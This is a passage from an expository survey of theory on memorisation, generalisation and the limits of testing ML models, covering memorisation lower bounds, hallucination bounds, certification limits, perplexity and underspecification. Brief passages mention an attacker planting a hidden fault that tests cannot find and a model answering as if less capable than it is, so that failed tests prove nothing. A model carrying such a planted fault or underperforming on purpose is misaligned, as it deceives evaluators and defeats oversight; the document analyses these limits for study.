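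Arpit and colleagues concluded from their experiments with dropout and similar techniques that memorising isn't necessary for learning. Feldman replies that almost all of their networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly while getting at most 78% of test examples right. A gap that large means the networks had memorised many real labels.

Another test comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result. A strict limit prevents a model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a study in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers. The random noise added during private training could account for part of the loss, but other studies he cites found that the errors fell mostly on unusual examples and that accuracy dropped more for under-represented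 groups.

### Storing details that don't matter

Memorising a label may take only a few bits. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that some tasks require a learner to store far more, including details irrelevant to the answer.

In one of their tasks, each example is a long string of binary features, and the learner must identify its type. Each type fixes a small random subset of the features and leaves the rest to chance. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each type fixes 300. Two examples of the same type agree on those 300 and on about half of the remaining 9,700, or about 5,150 features. Two unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, give or take 50, so the difference is usually easy to detect.

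A learner that has seen only one example of a type can't know which 300 features matter. If it kept 100 features at random, on average about 51.5 of them would match another example of the same type and 50 would match an unrelated one. Chance typically shifts either number by 5, so the difference is too small to tell the two apart reliably. The learner therefore has to keep most of the example, even though 97% of what it keeps is irrelevant.

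Brown and colleagues proved that cleverer ways of summarising the example don't avoid this. For n examples of d bits each, every learner with near-optimal accuracy produces a model with excess memorisation proportional to nd, a constant fraction of the dataset. In another of their tasks, a stand-in for next-word prediction, the model has to contain almost all the information in a large subset of its examples. The theorem doesn't imply that an attacker could recover this information in practice, but Brown and colleagues did recover singletons from small neural networks trained on artificial data, using only the networks' outputs.

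Having several examples of the same type can reduce how much a learner must memorise, because it can see which features always agree and discard most of the others. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu found that in the task with fixed features, each extra example of a type cuts the minimum excess memorisation to about a quarter of its previous value. In another task, where the learner has to recognise members of a cluster whose signal is spread thinly over d measurements, the minimum falls only in proportion to 1/n for n examples, so ten examples reduce it to about a tenth.

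The proof measures how much information is lost between examples. A model's information about a new example comes only from the training data, and two examples of the same type are only weakly related. If at most a thousandth of a model's information about its training examples carries over to a new one, the model must store at least 1,000 bits to have one useful bit about the new example. With more training examples, a larger fraction carries over, so the model needs to store less.

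A larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove the need to memorise, because in a long-tailed distribution more data also brings in new rare types. Feldman and colleagues extended their result to mixtures of clusters and found that each cluster's contribution to the total depends on how many examples it has, with the rarest clusters contributing most.

### When memorising is avoidable

These theorems depend on the types having little in common. Brown and colleagues assume that the types are independent, which they admit is "a significant simplification" for language or images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell them apart.

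Feldman's theorem is strictly about fitting rare examples, which requires memorising them only when their labels can't be inferred from the other examples. Sums with long chains of carries are rare, but a learner with the carrying rule gets them right whether or not they were in its training set, so their memorisation scores are zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a good model of addition has to memorise sums. But a model does have to store a person's birthday, because it doesn't follow from anyone else's. Most real tasks probably contain both kinds of example.

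Whether accurate models have to memorise also depends on how memorisation is defined. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) reviews work that uses conditional mutual information. To compute it, we take n pairs of examples, toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set, and measure how many bits the trained model reveals about the coin tosses. The total can't exceed n bits, however long the examples are, whereas Brown and colleagues' measure also grows with the length of the examples.

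For certain optimisation problems, Attias and colleagues proved in 2024 that there is a trade-off between accuracy and a low score on this measure. In 2025 Sefidgaran and colleagues showed that, for the same problems, a suitable random compression of the learned model can avoid the memorisation. Liu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is "highly notion- and representation-dependent", so it may be unavoidable for some kinds of output and avoidable for others. This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, because their theorem concerns different tasks and covers every learner, including one that compresses its model. But it does mean we can't infer that all accurate learners must memorise from the fact that some must.

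Liu and colleagues also show that a low score limits how well an attacker can identify the training data. Suppose an attacker examines a model and marks at least 80% of its training examples as having been in the training set. If the model reveals few bits per training example and the dataset is large, the attacker will, with nearly the same probability, also mark almost 80% of fresh examples, which makes the marks nearly useless for identifying the training data.

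### Combining memorised pieces

When types do share something, memorising can become more useful. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model, which works much like a shop receipt. Each example is a basket of a few items with fixed prices, and the learner sees the items and the total but not the individual prices. If a rare item appears on one receipt alongside common items whose prices the learner already knows, the learner can find its price by subtraction. Once it has done this for several rare items, it can work out the total for a new basket that contains them, even if no customer has bought them together.

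Zhou and colleagues proved that this works for nearly all the rare items when most receipts contain at most one of them. If the totals contain random errors, the learner memorises those too, so the expected squared error for a new basket grows in proportion to the number of rare items the basket contains.

They found similar behaviour in neural networks that had to add three handwritten digits. They also inserted characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared only once in training. Networks that had memorised their training data could handle new combinations with two such characters, while networks with heavy weight decay, which discouraged memorising, did much worse. Networks that processed all three images as a single picture also did much worse, whether or not they had memorised. The linear model and the successful networks were already designed to add separate pieces together.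 The experiments therefore show that memorised pieces are useful to a model with the right structure, but not that memorising creates that structure.

Shintani's baseline for addition similarly stored single-column facts and chained them together. Both systems get new inputs right because they have a general way to combine what they have memorised, so memorising and learning are not mutually exclusive.

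### How much a language model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training GPT-style models on random strings. The strings had no patterns, so a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models had roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters and stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until the models reached capacity. With larger datasets, they stored less about individual passages and generalised more.

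If larger models also store about 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 3.6 bits of storage for every 20 tokens. The normally trained GPT-2 network that Lotfi and colleagues tested needed 4.35 bits for each new token, so 20 tokens contain about 87 bits that general patterns don't predict. The model therefore has room for about 4% of that detail. It can't be a lookup table for most of its training text, although 4% of a very large dataset is still a lot of text.

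Limited storage matters most for facts that don't follow from any pattern. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) asked how well a model with a fixed amount of memory can separate true statements of this kind from false ones. They assumed that the model had seen every true statement in training, that it could treat everything else as false, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

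Their theorem gives the minimum number of bits per fact for any level of accuracy. A model that accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. One way to approach this limit is to store a short fingerprint of each fact. Suppose a program stores a 5-bit fingerprint of each person's birthday and accepts any date that matches it. The true date always matches, but so do about 11 of the 364 false dates, or 1 in 32. Each extra bit halves the number of false dates the program accepts, but if the supply of false statements is unlimited, rejecting all of them would take unlimited memory.

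A model that is short of memory may be confident in false statements instead of expressing doubt. Guo and Li proved that, under the standard training loss, the best use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every true statement and a small share of false ones, and none to the rest. Any confidence cut-off that rejects these false statements therefore also rejects the facts.

Guo and Li tested this on small transformers that learned 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models gave some strings that weren't on the list the same high confidence as strings that were, and the minimum memory needed for the observed error rates was only about 12% less than the models used. These models stored about 2 bits per parameter, a little over half of Morris and colleagues' figure, which came from a different task and measurement method. When Guo and Li fine-tuned the language model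 Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 ID numbers or real book numbers, it was also within about 22% of the theoretical limit, but it stored less than 0.3 bits per trainable parameter. The memory available for a particular set of facts can therefore be far smaller than the model's size suggests.

### Facts seen only once

Some errors would remain even with unlimited memory, because the training data don't contain every fact. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated language model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must produce false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Their proof applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns.

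The argument uses a statistical estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The chance that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of the dataset made up of facts that appear exactly once, because each of these would have been new if it had come last. In Feldman's Zipf example, 17% of the examples belong to types that appear only once, so about 17% of future inputs will belong to unseen types. A learner guessing among ten labels gets nine-tenths of those wrong, so the lowest achievable error is about 15%. A calibrated language model likewise has to give a matching share of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the much more numerous false ones, so most of what it generates from this share is false.

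In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the argument by relating a model's errors in generating statements to its errors in judging whether statements are valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model, which hasn't been further trained as an assistant, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid this bound by answering that it doesn't know. Guo and Li point out that calibration forces a model to give some probability to unseen facts, but their own result doesn't assume calibration and holds even when every fact is in the training data.

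Neither result is much evidence about whether a model has learned a rule. A model that makes up a birthday may still add correctly, because birthdays don't follow a rule that it could have learned. False statements about arbitrary facts are evidence of missing data or limited memory. Only mistakes in cases that a rule covers are evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

### Separating rules from facts

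Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, made this distinction exact. In their model of the world, some facts are atomic, meaning that nothing else implies them, and others follow from atomic facts by rules. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about families implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training set is a random selection of both kinds of fact. The information that a trained model contains about it then splits into three parts:

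information about the rules + information about atomic facts, given the rules + excess memorisation

Excess memorisation here means what someone who already knew all the facts could learn from a model about which of them were in its training set. A model with no excess memorisation may still have memorised thousands of birthdays, because birthdays are facts about the world rather than accidents of sampling. People who say that a model has "merely memorised" often don't distinguish between these two kinds of stored information.

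Xu and colleagues proved that all three parts compete for the same memory. Suppose a model can hold 100,000 bits and has to accept each of 10,000 atomic facts. If it used all its memory for these facts, it would have 10 bits per fact and would have to accept at least about 1 in 1,000 false statements. If the rules took up 20,000 bits, it would have 8 bits per fact and would have to accept at least about 1 in 256. A model can therefore learn the rules well and have a small generalisation gap, but still be unreliable about facts that don't follow from the rules.

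They also trained transformers of several sizes on artificial family-style facts. With the number of training facts fixed, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made models of the same size accept more false atomic facts. Small and medium models generally did best when rule-derived facts made up an intermediate share of the training data. Larger models were less sensitive to both the number of rules and the share of rule-derived facts. These results fit the idea that rules and facts compete for memory, but the experiments didn't measure how many bits went to each, so slower or less complete training on the harder tasks could also explain some of the errors.

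## What a finite test can certify

An accurate model may combine rules with memorised examples, and neither its size nor its training error shows how much it relies on each. A held-out test can still measure how often the model is right, however it produces its answers. A few thousand questions are enough to certify average accuracy quite precisely. But people who say that a model has learned addition often mean that it gets every sum right. No practical number of questions can certify that unless something links the model's performance on the tested sums to its performance on the rest.

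### Average accuracy

Suppose a tester draws m fresh questions independently from some distribution, puts them to a model that nobody will change afterwards, and marks each answer right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the compression bounds, limits how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on that distribution. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the two-sided form: the chance that they differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound to 5% gives m = ln 40 / (2t²). A margin of 2 percentage points takes about 4,600 questions, and a margin of 1 point takes four times as many.

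These numbers don't depend on the model's size. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for any score between 0 and 1, such as how often a model cites a web address that doesn't exist. A test needs fewer questions when the score is close to 0 or 1.

When a model makes no mistakes on the test, a simpler calculation gives a tighter result. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss these failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

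The faulty addition rule fails on only 0.01% of pairs, so it would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes about 30,000 random tests, and a fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many. These guarantees also require fresh questions, so they fail if the model was trained on the test questions or if its developers used those questions to choose the model.

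The usual error bar can understate the uncertainty in a small test's result. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) discusses a tool-use benchmark of only 20 tasks. If a model got all 20 right, the usual formula would give an error bar of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

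Comparisons between models are noisier still, because both scores contain error. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, and each answers a separate set of 2,000 questions. Their scores will differ by more than 2.5 points about one time in twenty by chance alone. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public ranking of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

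Marking answers can take far more work than collecting questions, for example when experts have to judge each one. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can pass most of this work to the model's owner without trusting the owner. In the simplest version, the auditor collects a few thousand questions, the owner marks all the model's answers, and the auditor re-marks a random sample. An owner who inflates the score by 2 percentage points has to misreport at least 2% of the answers, so re-marking 150 answers would expose a false mark about 95% of the time.

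The auditor still has to collect the full set of questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for scores that aren't close to 0 or 100%, the number of fresh questions must grow in proportion to 1/g², where g is the size of the error the auditor wants to detect. This holds however much the auditor communicates with the owner.

### A hidden block of failures

Certifying that a model is right across a whole task family is much harder. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a task as a source of questions together with a rule for judging the answers. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the model responds to each task in a chosen family. For addition, each pair of numbers can be a task, and the capability might be the average error over all pairs, the error on the worst pair, or the number of pairs the model gets wrong.

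The tester may choose questions in any way, including at random or based on earlier answers, but sees only what the model returns. To certify a capability, the tester must produce an estimate that, for every model in some class, is close to the truth with high probability.

Wu and colleagues prove that nobody can certify the number of failures in this way if the failures can follow any pattern that a fairly small circuit of logic gates can compute. Their proof uses the 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits. The tester can ask T questions and wants to know the number of failures to within M.

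1. Imagine that a coin toss decides which of two models the tester faces. One is flawless. The other fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, at a random position, and is right everywhere else.
2. Suppose that the tester follows a fixed plan, in which each question may depend on earlier answers. As long as every answer is right, the plan leads to the same T questions for both models.
3. Each question has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2ⁿ of falling inside the block, so the chance that any of them does is at most about T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ. Assume that this is no more than 1/4.
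4. A tester who faces the flawed model then has at least a 3/4 chance of seeing only right answers, exactly as with the flawless one.
5. After seeing only right answers, the tester has to give the same estimate in both cases. No number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the estimate is wrong for one of the models.
6. If it is wrong for the flawed model, the tester fails at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of the time. If it is wrong for the flawless model, the tester fails at least half the time.
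7. A tester who chooses questions at random is in effect choosing a fixed plan at random, so the overall failure rate is still at least 3/8. At least one particular model must therefore defeat this tester more than a third of the time.

With 64-bit inputs and M = 1,000, the assumption in step 3 holds for any T up to 2⁶²/2,001, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. Even that many questions can't reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with 2,001. Asking them at a million a second would take about 73 years.

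Two numbers between 0 and about 4.3 billion make one 64-bit input. The flawed model might add perfectly unless the first number is 1,234,567,890 and the second is between 5,000 and 7,000. These inputs form a single block, so the fault takes only two comparisons, one with each end of the block, and the flawed model is barely more complicated than the flawless one. The theorem holds even when the tester can ask far more questions than the number of bits needed to write the circuit down.

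### When rare failures matter

If a model fails on 2,001 of 2⁶⁴ inputs, its failure rate is about 1 in 10¹⁶, which is negligible for average accuracy. The theorem is consistent with this. If the tester wants to know the number of failures only to within 0.1% of all inputs, the theorem rules out success with up to about 125 questions, and 3,000 are plenty to distinguish a flawless model from one that fails on 0.1% of inputs. T questions can detect failure rates down to roughly 1/T, and a tester can't do much better without knowing something about where the failures are.

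But a negligible failure rate isn't enough for a claim of exact correctness. A single failure would refute the claim that a model has learned the rule of addition, and not just a very good approximation to it.

Rare failures also add up over repeated use. After 3,000 perfect tests, the failure rate could still be almost 0.1%, and a service that answers a million questions a day would then fail nearly 1,000 times a day. A failure rate of 1 in 100 million would almost certainly go undetected in 3,000 tests, but it would cause about ten failures a day in a service that answers a billion questions daily. Some faults remain unimportant even with heavy use. At a billion random questions a day, the model with 2,001 failures would take about 25,000 years on average to give its first wrong answer.

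*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats test sets of billions of queries as impractical, so it extrapolates from smaller ones. The method estimates the probability that the model produces an unwanted output for each test query, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast how high that probability would get in a much larger set. This can predict failures too rare to appear in the test set, but only if the pattern continues and future queries resemble past ones.

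Attackers don't choose their inputs at random. An attacker who can only query the model has as much trouble finding a hidden block as the tester does. But one who planted the fault, or who can inspect the model's parameters, may be able to find it directly. The attacker can then use the same input repeatedly, so the failure rate on random inputs is a poor guide to the possible damage.

### When a few tests are enough

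The impossibility proof requires a class that contains models that are almost right. Wu and colleagues point out that the parity functions, which Gastpar and colleagues also used, include no such models, because any two of them disagree on half of all inputs. If the tester knows that a model computes a parity function, a few random inputs are enough to check whether it is the right one. For 64-bit inputs, the tester can identify the function exactly with 64 inputs, each with a single bit set to 1, because each output shows whether the function counts that bit.

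People rarely know this much about a trained network, which might compute a parity function with exceptions. Talwar shows that it isn't enough to check that the model is close to some parity function and gets a set of known questions right. A model could pass both checks by answering the known questions correctly and following a different parity function everywhere else, and it would still be wrong on about half of all inputs.

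A self-corrector can deal with such exceptions. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* defines it as a procedure that takes a program that is right on many inputs and uses it to find the right answer for any input with high probability. The computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed the idea for testing ordinary programs. To find the parity of an input x:

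1. Choose a random string r, and make a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1.
2. Ask the model about both strings. Record 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they differ.
3. Repeat with new random strings, and take the majority result.

This works because each bit that is 1 in x is 1 in exactly one of the two strings, while each bit that is 0 in x has the same value in both and cancels out. Each string on its own is completely random, so a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs gets both strings right at least 98% of the time, for any x. The majority answer from 11 repetitions is then wrong less than once in ten million times.

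A similar trick can check that the model is close to a parity function without using any known answers. In each round, the tester chooses two random strings, combines them into a third by the same flipping rule, and checks that the model's answer for the third is 1 exactly when its answers for the other two differ. The probability that a model passes a round is at most 1 minus the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the nearest parity function, according to a result described in *Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (2020). If the model disagreed with every parity function on at least 1% of inputs, it would pass every one of 300 rounds less than 5% of the time.

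Together, these procedures can certify that the model, when used with the self-corrector, will answer any input correctly, apart from a tiny chance of error each time. After 300 successful rounds, the tester runs the self-corrector on the 64 inputs with a single 1 to find which parity function the model is close to. The combination passes if that function is the right one. The whole test takes about 2,300 queries and requires no assumptions about the model. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it certifies only the combination, and the model by itself may still fail on a hidden block.

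This is possible because, in this task, the answer for any input follows from the answers for random inputs. The same is true of low-degree polynomials, including addition on a clock face, where the numbers wrap round. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for summarising a document or giving medical advice. Talwar does see some resemblance between self-correction and shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions.

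### Testing in several environments

A model can do well on average and still do badly on a group of inputs. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A failure that is rare in those data could happen on nearly every trip for someone who lives in a snowy region.

Wu and colleagues consider a list of environments, each with its own distribution of questions, and ask how many questions a tester needs to estimate the error rate in every environment to within ε. For m environments, the number is proportional to m/ε² in the worst case, so the tester can't do much better than test each one separately. In the proof, each environment has a single question of its own, which the model answers partly at random, so answers in one environment carry no information about the others. Estimating only the highest error rate takes no fewer questions, because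 any environment could have it.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 10,400 questions for each of 100 environments, or just over a million in total, is enough for 95% confidence that all 100 estimates are within 2 points of the true values.

When environments overlap, a tester needs fewer questions, because one question can serve several environments. Suppose 80% of the questions at one school are additions and 20% subtractions, and another school has the opposite proportions. A tester can use equal numbers of each and reweight the results for each school. For the school that mostly adds, each addition counts 80/50 = 1.6 times and each subtraction 20/50 = 0.4 times.

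The χ² divergence measures how uneven these weights are. It is the average of (weight − 1)² over the test distribution. For either school, this is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36. Given a list of environments, the tester chooses the test distribution that makes the largest divergence for any environment on the list as small as possible. That minimised value is the list's χ²-radius, V. For the two schools, equal numbers are the best choice, so V is 0.36.

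Wu and colleagues prove that a number of questions proportional to (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² is enough, where δ is the chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. With a thousand schools whose proportions all lie between those of the first two, V would still be 0.36. If the environments don't overlap at all, the tester does best to divide the questions equally among them. Each question then has weight m for its own environment and zero for the others, so V is m − 1 and there is no saving.

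They also prove that the amount of testing needed must grow with V if the tester's questions cover the environments reasonably evenly. Whether this limit applies to every tester is still open. The log m factor is unavoidable even when V is at most 1. Overlap can make testing manageable even with infinitely many environments. For example, if each input is a string of k independent bits, and each possible probability of a 1 is a separate environment, the amount of testing needed grows only slightly faster than √k.

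This requires the tester to know the environments well enough to calculate the weights. That is realistic for exam questions in known proportions, but much less realistic for the requests people send to a chatbot. The guarantee also doesn't cover environments that aren't on the list.

### Comparing generated text with real text

People also judge language models by how closely their output resembles real text, in which case there may be no right answer to check. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) examines which measures of this resemblance can be used to compare two models. The tester may know the exact probability each model gives to every possible text, but knows the distribution of real text only through a finite sample.

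| Measure | What a large enough sample can show |
|---|---|
| Gap between the model's texts and real ones in the average result of one bounded test, such as whether a program runs | The size of the gap, as accurately as the tester likes |
| The same gap for an unbounded test, such as length with no upper limit | No reliable comparison |
| Largest gap over a class of yes/no tests with finite VC dimension | The size of the gap, as accurately as the tester likes |
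| Largest gap over all possible yes/no tests (total variation distance) | Which model is closer, but only to within a factor of 3 |
| KL divergence | No reliable comparison |

Unbounded tests fail because one very rare text with an enormous value can completely change the average. Total variation distance is bounded, but there are so many possible texts that no realistic sample can cover all the yes/no tests at once.

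A tester can still make a rough choice between two models by using the set of texts to which model 1 gives a higher probability than model 2 does. The tester measures the share of real texts that fall in this set and picks the model whose probability for the set is closer to that share. With enough data, the chosen model is at most about three times as far from the truth as the other, and Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor. If the better model is 5 points from the truth, the tester may therefore choose one that is 15 points away.

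The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also determines the length of a requential code, is the average over real texts of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. A real text to which the model assigns almost no probability can add a huge amount to this average. Aiyer and colleagues use this to construct a case in which no tester can do better than guessing.

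Suppose that only three texts are possible, and that one of them has nearly all the probability. Of the other two, A and B, model 1 gives A a probability of one in a million and B practically none, and model 2 does the reverse. One of the models matches the true distribution exactly, but the tester doesn't know which. If it is model 1, then model 1 has a divergence of 0, and model 2's divergence can be arbitrarily large if its probability for A is small enough. For a divergence of about 10 nats, that probability has to be one in a million times e^(−10,000,000).

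A sample of 1,000 texts has about a 99.9% chance of containing neither A nor B. If it contains neither, the tester sees the same sample whichever model is right. Allowing an answer that is correct only to within some factor doesn't help, because the right model's divergence is 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0.

This is a problem for perplexity, one of the most common scores for language models. Perplexity is based on the average negative log probability that a model gives to real texts, and lower is better. Over the whole distribution, this average equals the KL divergence plus a constant that is the same for every model, so people often treat lower perplexity as evidence that a model is closer to real text. But a finite sample may leave out the texts that determine which model is closer.

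Perplexity can also give rare texts too much influence. Suppose a model matches the true distribution of documents perfectly, except that it gives no probability to one text that makes up 0.1% of them. Its total variation distance from that distribution is 0.1 percentage points. But its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as that text appears in the sample, so a mediocre model with finite perplexity will score better.

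Aiyer and colleagues prove that perplexity ranks two models by total variation distance, up to a small error, if at least one of them gives every text nearly its true probability. They think this supports the use of perplexity in practice. However, the condition is very hard to meet for whole documents. If a model's probability for each token were too high by 0.1%, its probability for a 1,000-token document would be too high by a factor of 2.7.

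A better defence is that the bad case for KL divergence requires extremely small probabilities, which testers can exclude. Talwar notes that one can often adjust a model's predictions to keep its loss within fixed limits. For example, mixing 99% of the model's prediction with 1% of a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens would give every token a probability of at least 1 in 5 million. The loss per token could then never exceed about 15.4 nats, and the adjustment would add at most about 0.01 nats to the loss on any token. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 44,000 independent documents would then be enough to estimate the average loss per token to within 0.1 nats. This estimate would be a sound measure of average prediction but little evidence about how the model handles very rare texts.

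### Existence, reliability and absence

One success can be enough to show that an ability exists, provided that luck and memory can't explain it. A correct answer to a single yes/no question is almost worthless as evidence, because a guess is right half the time. But a correct product of two random 20-digit numbers is nearly conclusive evidence that the model can sometimes multiply such numbers, because the answer has about 40 digits, too many to guess, and almost certainly nobody has asked that question before. This success isn't evidence that the model will get the next product right.

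To claim that a model is reliable is to claim that it succeeds in most cases, so testing the claim requires a large sample from a stated distribution. If the model chooses its answers partly at random, the test also requires repeated attempts at the same task, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as a separate measurement. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks has the same average score as one with an 80% chance of success on every task. But if each agent attempts every task three times, the consistent one succeeds all three times on 80% of tasks, and the erratic one on only about 51%. Users can learn which tasks not to give the consistent agent, but they can't avoid the erratic agent's failures this way because it can fail on any task.

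Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Shintani's small transformer, for example, could add two-digit numbers but almost always failed when they had a leading zero. A tester who tried only numbers with leading zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't add two-digit numbers.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this asymmetry. If a model can't tell apart two questions that need different answers, it must get at least one wrong, so a tester who asks both will see a failure. But a model that can tell them apart may still answer as if it couldn't, in which case no test based only on answers would distinguish it from a weaker model. Passing therefore shows that a model can tell at least these questions apart, but failing doesn't show that it can't unless the tester can assume the model is cooperating.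 The result only concerns telling inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient.

A tester can still certify a narrower claim about what a model can't do. If the model fails all 3,000 randomly chosen questions with a fixed prompt, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its success rate on such questions, with that prompt, is below about 0.1%. To conclude that the model can't do the task at all, the tester also needs a reason to think that no other prompt would work.

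## Equal test scores, different learned functions

A held-out test can measure a model's average accuracy precisely without determining which function the model has learned. The usual argument ends by inferring that a model that has extracted some structure has extracted the one we name, such as addition. That inference is safe only if no other structure would have produced the same score. Often many would, and chance can determine which one a model learns.

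### Fifty networks with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out examples. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days someone stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Suppose the data show a rate of 0.2, or about 22% a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits this, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic, and with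 the second, about 1.5%. More case counts from the same early weeks wouldn't help to choose between the pairs, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would settle it.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that made the best use of those data would rely on it, and all such models would fail in the same way in a clinic that didn't use ink. If the problem is underspecification, identically trained models should fail in different ways.

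To look for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. They then tested the copies on artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test photos and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test photos | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
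|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The spread in the networks' scores was about 24 times as large on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary photos barely predicted its score on damaged ones. Even on ordinary photos, the networks had learned different functions. On average, two networks disagreed on about 16% of the ImageNet test photos and about 51% of the ObjectNet photos.

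The seed doesn't explain most of the failure, though. The networks lost an average of 56 points on pixelated photos, far more than they differed from one another. Underspecification explains the differences between networks, but something all 50 shared must explain the average loss.

The spread was larger in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained Google's language model BERT from scratch with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the models' answers and the share of women who actually work in each profession ranged from 0.3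 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Someone who trained only one of these models could not have told from its good test score how much the model relied on gender.

### When the rule stays the same but the inputs change

It is tempting to reply that addition is the same rule for large numbers as for small ones, so a model that has learned it on small numbers should carry it over. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a constant rule isn't enough. Their learner gets labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, and has to do well on the target. They examined three common assumptions:

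- Covariate shift: any given input has the same correct label in both distributions, or the same chance of each label.
- Similar inputs: the functions in the learner's hypothesis class can't be used to tell the two distributions apart very well.
- A shared solution: some function in the class has a low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared solution are together enough to limit a function's error on the target. That error can exceed the function's error on the source by at most the distance between the two distributions plus the combined error of the best shared function. Ben-David and colleagues showed that covariate shift can't replace either condition, although it sounds at least as strong.

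Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the class again contains only cut-off rules (yes up to some number, no above it). The source distribution consists of the 500 odd numbers, whose correct labels are all no, and the target distribution consists of the 500 even numbers. The two distributions are very similar, because the share of the odd numbers that falls in any range is within 0.2 percentage points of the share of the even numbers. Covariate shift also holds, because no number appears in both distributions, so no label can change.

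But the even numbers could all be yes or all be no. The learner receives the same data either way, so it must give the same answers, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. In at least one case it is wrong on at least half the target, whatever method it uses and however much data it has. This example lacks a shared solution, because if the even numbers are all yes, no cut-off rule does well on both distributions.

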